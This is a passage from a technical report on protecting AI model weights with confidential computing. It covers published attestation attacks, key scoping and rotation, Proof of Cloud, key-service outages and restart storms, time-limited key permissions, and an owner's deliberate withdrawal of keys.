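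AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first stage a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it is impossible on newer firmware. AMD told Shen and Qin that the second stage needed no action because it depends on the first. That is unconvincing because someone who controls the host can reinstall the old firmware, and AMD designed the versioned keys to make such a rollback harmless. A model owner who doesn't trust the host would do better to exclude Milan processors from the release policy.

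The other software-only attack, *Mior* (2026), redirects the AMD security processor's memory traffic to a device that the attacker controls. The processor's start-up checks pass, but important memory protections are never set up. The host can then read and change a confidential machine's memory or forge its attestation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* covers a similar routing flaw and lists firmware fixes and the version values that patched machines report. Requiring the new values should protect a model owner against this kind of flaw, as long as the attacker can't also forge them.

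| Attack | Published | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Physical | Forged SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, with control of the operating system | Forged SGX and TDX attestations, and a key read from an AMD confidential machine |
| Milan seed extraction | May 2026 | Control of the host and its firmware | Forged SEV-SNP attestations for any firmware version |
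| DDRop | September 2026 | Physical, with control of the server | Forged TDX attestations, and interference with AMD machines |
| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the host | Forged SEV-SNP attestations, and access to protected memory |

### How much one stolen key exposes

The damage depends on how much data the stolen key can decrypt. In a hypothetical service, 200 customers each send 1,000 prompts a day, spread evenly over ten models. A thief records a year of encrypted traffic and then steals one prompt key, which the service has never replaced.

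| What the key covers | Recorded prompts exposed | Future prompts exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 73 million | 200,000 a day |
| One model | 7.3 million | 20,000 a day |
| One customer | 365,000 | 1,000 a day |
| One session | That session's prompts | None after the session ends |

If the service replaced the key for everything each day and erased the old one, the thief could read at most 200,000 recorded prompts instead of 73 million. Replacing keys can therefore protect past data too, but only if the service does it before the theft. Secret Network had used one seed from the start, so its whole history was at risk.

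Giving each customer a separate key also calls for a narrow release policy. If the same policy covers all 200 customers' keys, a thief with a forged attestation can request each key in turn. The policy should tie each customer's key to particular machines or require the customer's approval before release.

Unlike data that arrives day by day, a model's weights can all be stolen in a single decryption, and replacing the key afterwards protects only later versions. Giving each customer's site its own weight key doesn't reduce this loss, since every site has the same model, but it lets the owner cut off one site without disturbing the others. The release log would also show which site's key had gone to a suspicious machine. Using a separate key for each model at least stops the theft of one key from exposing the owner's other models.

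### Retired software that can still get keys

An attacker doesn't need to forge an attestation if the key service still approves software with a known vulnerability. Suppose version 7 of an inference server has a bug that lets a malicious prompt take control of the program. The engineers move every server to version 8, but nobody removes version 7 from the reference values. Even though no production server still runs version 7, an attacker who controls a suitable machine can start it, pass attestation with genuine evidence, receive the weight key and then exploit the bug.

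This mistake is easy to make because everything keeps working if nobody removes the measurement for version 7, whereas if nobody adds the one for version 8, the new servers can't start and someone notices within minutes.

NVIDIA expects the reference-value store to handle expiry and revocation. An owner could have each measurement expire after 30 days unless someone renews it, so the old version would eventually be removed even if everyone forgot about it. The owner would then have to make sure someone renews the current one.

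The list of acceptable hardware can become outdated in the same way. Secret Network accepted processors vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak because it relied on Intel's timetable for rejecting them. The researchers recommended that the network automatically freeze registration whenever someone discloses a new SGX flaw. A model owner could do this for one processor family at a time, which would temporarily block some healthy servers but avoid leaving the weights exposed while waiting for the chip maker to act.

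### Replacing keys after a compromise

A thief who can still pass attestation can request the replacement key. The owner should therefore first stop releasing keys to the affected machines or software, then create new keys that don't depend on any stolen root, and finally move users and stored data to the new keys.

Secret Network handled the 2025 attacks better than the 2022 one. Before WireTap became public, it made an upgrade that stopped new nodes from joining, limited the network to a list of trusted nodes and replaced the seed. The replacement was a precaution, as Secret Network had no evidence that anyone else had stolen the old seed. Anyone who did have the old seed could still read transactions encrypted under it.

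Revoking a chip's certificate also helps, but only after someone finds out that an attacker has extracted its key. Unlike the researchers, a thief who wanted to keep stealing models would not report the attack.

### Lists of known machines and Proof of Cloud

A list of permitted processors protects against a stolen key even if nobody has discovered the theft. If a model owner uses 400 servers and the broker accepts only those 400 chips, it will reject attestations signed with a key extracted from an attacker's second-hand server. Apple keeps such a list of its machines in Google's data centres, and dstack's contracts can restrict an application to approved machines. Chuang and colleagues also recommend this approach. The list takes little work to maintain for a stable fleet, although every replacement processor needs a new entry.

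A list works only if trustworthy parties control the machines on it, which attestation alone can't show. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) defines "Proof of Cloud" as a cryptographic proof that the hardware belongs to a known data-centre operator, and compares two ways to provide it.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement gives each installed machine an identifier, which the processor includes in its attestations. The data-centre operator signs a statement that the identifier belongs to its inventory, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation matches the one in the statement. Resetting the machine creates a new identifier and makes the old statement useless, which helps after a suspected theft. According to *Physical integrity*, Intel had published the specification but not yet the tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

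Flashbots' Data Center Execution Assurance links the attestation to a separate security chip that the infrastructure owner vouches for. It also checks the hypervisor, which Intel's method doesn't cover, but it takes more work to integrate.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance includes Phala, Secret Network and Flashbots, according to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*. It has started by using human witnesses to verify machines, and its first ceremony covered five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb (zkVerify, 2025). According to *Physical integrity*, this is unlikely to scale because people have to verify each processor. The alliance's specification also includes automatic checks and continuous monitoring, but neither was in use.

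Some cloud attestations already identify the operator. AWS signs Nitro attestations itself, and Azure's virtual security chip has a certificate from Microsoft. Secret Network planned to use that certificate to admit Azure machines without a vote. *Physical integrity* found no such signature in Google's attestations for its TDX and AMD machines. Someone could run Google's published firmware at home and produce an attestation that appeared to come from a Google data centre, though Google was reportedly working on a fix.

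Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge a weakness in Proof of Cloud. A dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine from its data centre, and the machine would keep passing until the endorsement expired or the operator updated its inventory. Endorsements that last a week rather than a year would shorten that period, but they wouldn't protect against an operator acting under a secret government order. *Physical integrity* notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters can forbid the recipient from telling its customers.

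These measures do little to protect a model on a customer's own site. The customer's servers would be on the list, and a proof of location would correctly place them in the customer's building. The model owner could ask the customer to rent space in an independent company's data centre, which might still satisfy a rule that data must stay in the country. If the servers have to stay in the customer's building, the owner should send only models whose theft it could tolerate.

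## When keys cannot be released: outages, restarts and deliberate refusal

Stricter release rules keep keys away from forged machines, but they also give a healthy server more ways to fail the check. A server that can't get its key can't decrypt its model. This can happen because a service breaks, a certificate expires or the model owner decides to stop releasing keys. The damage depends largely on how often servers need the key service.

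### At start-up, at renewal or for every request

If servers fetch the weight key only at start-up, an outage of the key service doesn't affect those already running. However, any server that restarts stays down until the outage ends, and the operator can't add servers to handle more traffic.

Suppose servers restart at random, once every 72 hours on average, because of crashes, patches and rescheduling. The share of the fleet lost by the end of an outage of *d* hours is

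1 − e^(−*d*/72)

A 7-hour outage removes about 9% of the servers (37 in a fleet of 400), and a 24-hour outage removes about 28% (113). An operator with 10% spare capacity would probably get through the shorter outage. But if a power cut or a faulty update reboots every server during the outage, the whole fleet goes down.

Other designs need the key service more often. A server may have to renew its permission to keep using the key, or ask the KMS to decrypt something for every request.

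| When the server needs the key service | Servers lost in a 7-hour outage |
|---|---|
| At start-up only | About 9%, or all after a simultaneous reboot |
| To renew a one-hour permission | All, within an hour |
| For every request | All, immediately |

A slow key service can be as disruptive as an outage if every request needs it. In *High response times on some KMS decrypt method calls*, Teban described a service on Google Cloud whose decryption calls still worked but took almost a minute, so users' requests timed out. Someone replying on Google's forum pointed to the June 2025 outage and suggested storing the key in the same region as the service. Teban had chosen a global key so that the service could move to another region.

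### How NVIDIA's design fails closed

NVIDIA's reference designs fetch the model key at start-up and fail closed. NVIDIA's *Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists checks for the Kubernetes version. If the broker or KMS is down, the workload must stop with an error that identifies the key, the request and the policy version. If attestation collateral is missing or out of date, verification must fail before the broker releases anything. If the model provider has disabled the key, decryption must fail at start-up, so that the "service does not run with stale access". The virtual-machine version has equivalent tests.

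Operators need the error details to tell an outage from a refusal, because both leave the server without a key. They can wait out an outage, but they need to talk to the model owner about a refusal.

NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* also limits emergency access. The platform operator may restart, delete, move or replace a pod, but gets no unencrypted keys and no interactive access that bypasses the model provider's protections. Emergency work that changes a measured component requires new reference values, as routine patching does.

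An engineer who fixes a server at 3 a.m. by replacing its driver may have to wake the model owner's reviewer to approve the change. Their organisations could avoid some of these calls by approving a few repair images in advance, but each one gives an attacker another image to try to exploit.

Restarting a misbehaving server is usually harmless, but during a key outage it can erase a working key that the server still has in memory. Operators should check that key release works before restarting anything, and pause automatic restarts and updates if it doesn't.

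### The services behind one release

A single key release can depend on at least six things.

| Dependency | What stops if it fails |
|---|---|
| KMS | Unwrapping of the weight key |
| Key broker | Key requests, even if the KMS works |
| Verifier | Approval of new attestations |
| Attestation collateral | Verification, once any stored copy expires |
| Identity service | Logins to the KMS or the cloud account |
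| Network | Communication between the other five |

If a release needs three independent services and each works 99.9% of the time, all three work together

0.999³ ≈ 99.7%

of the time. That means about 26 hours of downtime a year, compared with 9 for one service. With all six dependencies at 99.9%, the figure is about 52 hours.

The verifier can depend on another company's service. Intel Trust Authority checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (Intel, 2026). If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, and the nonce may expire during a long delay. An operator can use a local GPU verifier instead, but it still needs reference measurements and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's status page lists attestation, reference measurements and certificate status as separate services.

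A model owner should check what NVIDIA has promised about these services. NVIDIA (2025) offers a free version for research and development "AS-IS", without enterprise support. Intel strongly recommends using an NVIDIA access key in production, because without one NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability and may limit the number of requests.

The 26-hour estimate assumes that the services fail independently, which they often don't. In August 2026, fibre maintenance unexpectedly reduced network capacity between Google's data centres in Oregon. Google Cloud (2026) reports errors and delays in its KMS, identity, computing and storage services over the same 2 hours and 22 minutes. When services fail together, total downtime is lower than estimated because the outages overlap. But shared failures also make backups less useful, since a second KMS in the same region could have failed along with the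 first.

### What happened to key services in real outages

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud rejected many requests worldwide for about three hours. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), the fault was in new code for checking customers' quotas, which lacked proper error handling. A policy change with blank fields made the code crash in every region.

Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces Google's updates on the outage. Google listed Cloud KMS and its identity service among the affected products but gave no separate error rates for them. Existing rented servers kept running, so a server that already had its key could have continued, but one that needed Cloud KMS to start might have failed. Vertex AI, Google's service for running AI models, returned errors for some models for more than four hours after the main outage ended,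 though Google didn't attribute those errors to missing keys.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes the outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 to a fault that left a major database service in Northern Virginia without a working network address. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but customers had trouble launching new ones for about 14 hours.

AWS doesn't mention KMS in its summary, so the effect on key release is unclear. A server that failed to launch couldn't have used KMS even if KMS was working. The service that issues temporary AWS credentials also had errors during two periods, and a server without valid credentials can't use KMS. Some administrators couldn't sign in to the AWS console for the first hour and a half, which could have stopped a model owner from disabling a key.

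Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) describes the clearest failure of attestation itself. A process that produces Intel attestations stopped working on one physical server. For 201 minutes, none of the confidential machines on that server could get an attestation, and no new ones could launch. New machines presumably couldn't get keys, since dstack requires attestation before it releases them, but Phala doesn't mention key release or AI inference.

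Phala learned of the problem from a customer 71 minutes after it began, because nothing monitored the process. Such a fault is easy to miss while applications that are already running keep working. NVIDIA's acceptance tests include releasing a sample key to an approved pod. An operator could repeat that test every few minutes to find a fault before a real server needs its key.

Confidential machines can also fail to start for ordinary reasons. Microsoft's *Azure status history* reports that some confidential machines in the western US failed to deploy or start in February 2026 because of a storage disruption that followed a power failure.

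None of these reports describes a failed key release in an AI inference service. Such failures may be rare, but confidential inference is also new, and an operator could easily record a failed release as a server that didn't start. Pingoru's tally of NVIDIA's incidents, *Is NVIDIA NGC down?*, doesn't list the attestation services among the components most affected over the past year. That is weak evidence of reliability, since Pingoru monitors only eight components.

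Identity failures are better documented. Google Cloud's *All incidents reported for Identity and Access Management* lists seven for 2024, lasting from 22 minutes to just over five hours. Each affected one region or a small group of customers, so a model owner with servers in several regions would probably have kept most of its capacity.

### When every server restarts at once

A data centre in London that hosts one zone of Google's cloud lost power on 20 October 2026. The site had two power feeds, batteries and generators. One feed was disconnected for repairs when a cable fault cut the other, and a control system failed to start the generators because it detected voltage on the disconnected feed. Google Cloud (2026) reports that every virtual machine in the zone went down and that almost all had fully recovered after about six hours. Some customers couldn't move to neighbouring zones because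 those had too little spare capacity.

After an outage, thousands of inference servers may request keys within a few minutes. Suppose a broker can handle ten requests a second, its nonces last five minutes, and 6,000 servers start together. After five minutes, the broker has served 3,000 servers, and the nonces for the other 3,000 have expired. Those servers have to request new ones, and if the broker keeps processing requests with expired nonces, it may never catch up.

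AWS had a similar problem during its October outage. A management system tried to renew its leases on a very large number of physical servers, but the leases timed out before it finished. Retries added to the queue, and the system made no progress until engineers limited new work and restarted parts of the system. It took about three hours to recover after the original fault was fixed.

Google's June outage lasted longest in Iowa because programs overloaded a database as they restarted. Google plans to make such programs wait for random, increasing periods before retrying. After an identity outage in February 2026, Microsoft brought servers back with no traffic and then added it gradually over 100 minutes. A key broker could restart the same way, and issue each nonce only when it is nearly ready to check the evidence.

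Google also plans to let its quota system "fail open", so that a broken check no longer blocks requests. This is sensible for quotas because the worst result is some extra usage. But a key broker that failed open would release weights without checking who received them, and an attacker could cause an outage to obtain them.

### Replicas, caches and time-limited permission

Operators can make release more reliable without failing open, but each method weakens security somewhere.

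Replicas of the broker and KMS keep key release working if one machine fails, although each full copy of a key is another target. Replicas in a second region wouldn't necessarily have helped in June 2025, since Google's faulty policy reached every region within seconds. A replica at another company probably would have helped, but that company's administrators might then be able to obtain the key. Splitting the key among several operators can reduce the risks of both outages and key theft if their systems differ enough.

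All replicas also need the current release policy. If one is out of date, it may release the key to an image that the others have stopped trusting. AWS's outage began with a comparable mistake. A delayed process checked that its network plan was newer than the existing one, but by the time it applied the plan, another process had installed a later version, which the old plan then replaced. The same error in a list of reference values could restore approval for a vulnerable image. The broker should therefore check version numbers at the moment it applies a change.

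Cached collateral lets a verifier keep working when a chip maker's service is down, but the verifier then relies on an outdated revocation list, as it does on an isolated customer site. An operator could set the cache's maximum age at a day or two, which would be long enough to last through all the outages described here.

A confidential machine can keep the weight key in memory so that a crashed inference program can restart without contacting the broker. This adds little risk because the machine already had the key. A separate local cache for rebooting servers is riskier. It has to verify attestations and apply a policy, which makes it another key broker, and it would fail NVIDIA's test for disabled keys if it kept releasing them.

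With time-limited permission, a server may use the key for *L* hours and must then renew the permission or erase the key. A longer limit lets the server keep running through longer outages, but a server can keep using the key for up to *L* hours after the owner revokes its access.

The timing of renewals also affects how many servers an outage stops. Suppose permissions last 24 hours and each server renews only when its permission expires. When an outage begins, the servers' remaining times are evenly spread between 0 and 24 hours, so a 7-hour outage stops about 29% of them (7/24). If they instead renew every hour, each has at least 23 hours left, and none stops for lack of permission.

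| Permission | Renewal | Outage a running server can always survive | Longest a revoked server can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 5 minutes | 55 minutes | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 23 hours | 24 hours |
| 30 days | Every day | 29 days | 30 days |

These figures don't cover servers that reboot during an outage, which still need a new key release. The permission's expiry must also be checked against a clock that the host can't turn back, or a dishonest operator could keep the permission valid indefinitely.

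A short time limit on a server's permission to use a key helps end a customer's access, or stop servers with a newly discovered bug before anyone exploits it. It does not stop an attacker who has already copied the key, because only the approved software obeys the limit. A company running its own servers might reasonably choose a 24-hour limit, and shut down vulnerable servers directly if it can't wait that long.

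During the October outage, credentials on some machines running Redshift, AWS's database service, expired without being renewed. Automated software tried to replace those machines, but AWS couldn't launch new ones. Redshift was working for most customers by 2:21 a.m. on 20 October, but AWS didn't finish restoring the affected databases until more than 25 hours later. An inference operator should have each server retry a failed renewal until its permission expires, rather than replace the server.

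### When the key is gone for good

A server gives much the same error whether the KMS is temporarily down or the key no longer exists. Staff can therefore turn an outage into a permanent loss by deleting a key that seems broken or rebuilding the KMS from scratch. Before doing either, they should check whether the old key still exists and whether anyone has a backup.

The London power failure would have wiped the keys of a KMS that stored them only in always-running TEEs in that zone. Such a KMS needs replicas in several places with separate power supplies, or a backup outside the TEEs.

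Losing a weight key does the most damage when no unencrypted copy of the model exists. For models that need the strongest protection, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted copy is ready, to prevent theft. After that, losing the key would mean having to train the model again.

An owner who takes this step should first confirm that the backup works by using it to decrypt the weights in a protected environment. RAND's SL5 doesn't allow such a backup, a restriction that seems a poor trade-off for most commercial models.

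### Refusing on purpose

Under what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "controlled availability", the KMS for a particularly risky model stays offline until an inference server needs to decrypt the weights. An attacker who steals a KMS password can't use it over the network while the KMS is disconnected, and staff can watch the few key releases that occur.

Limiting the hours when the KMS releases keys suits a small number of servers that rarely restart. If 400 servers each restart every 72 hours on average, the fleet needs a key release about every 11 minutes. If the KMS were available for only one hour a day, about 27% of the servers would be down by the end of each 23-hour closure.

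Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow the KMS to be connected manually or automatically. Automatic connection is more convenient, but anyone who can trigger it can undo most of the protection. Manual connection requires people on call, and an attacker can still wait for them to connect the KMS. The staff should therefore compare each request with a planned server start, and disconnect the KMS if the two don't match.

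A model owner can also refuse by disabling a customer's key. This is useful if the licence has ended, the customer's site seems compromised or the model turns out to be dangerous. But withdrawal is slow if servers get the key only at start-up. If each server restarts every 72 hours on average, about 10% would still be running the model a week later. A customer that wants to keep using the model can avoid restarting its servers.

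Time-limited permission lets the owner withdraw access faster, but also gives the owner more power over the customer. If permission must be renewed every hour, the owner can shut down a model that a hospital uses within an hour over an unpaid bill, and so can anyone who breaks into the owner's broker. The owner's bankruptcy could also shut the model down without anyone intending it.

The customer can negotiate for a longer permission that the owner can't cancel early. A ninety-day permission would give the hospital time to move to another model, but the owner couldn't use the key service to stop a dangerous model during that period. Alternatively, an independent company could hold a backup key and release it under agreed conditions, such as the owner's insolvency. That company could expose the weights, so it would need protections as strong as the owner's.

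A hospital that depends on the model for urgent work should also have a backup model whose key or licence the same owner can't withdraw. It should practise switching to the backup before it has to, including for a day when none of its servers can restart.
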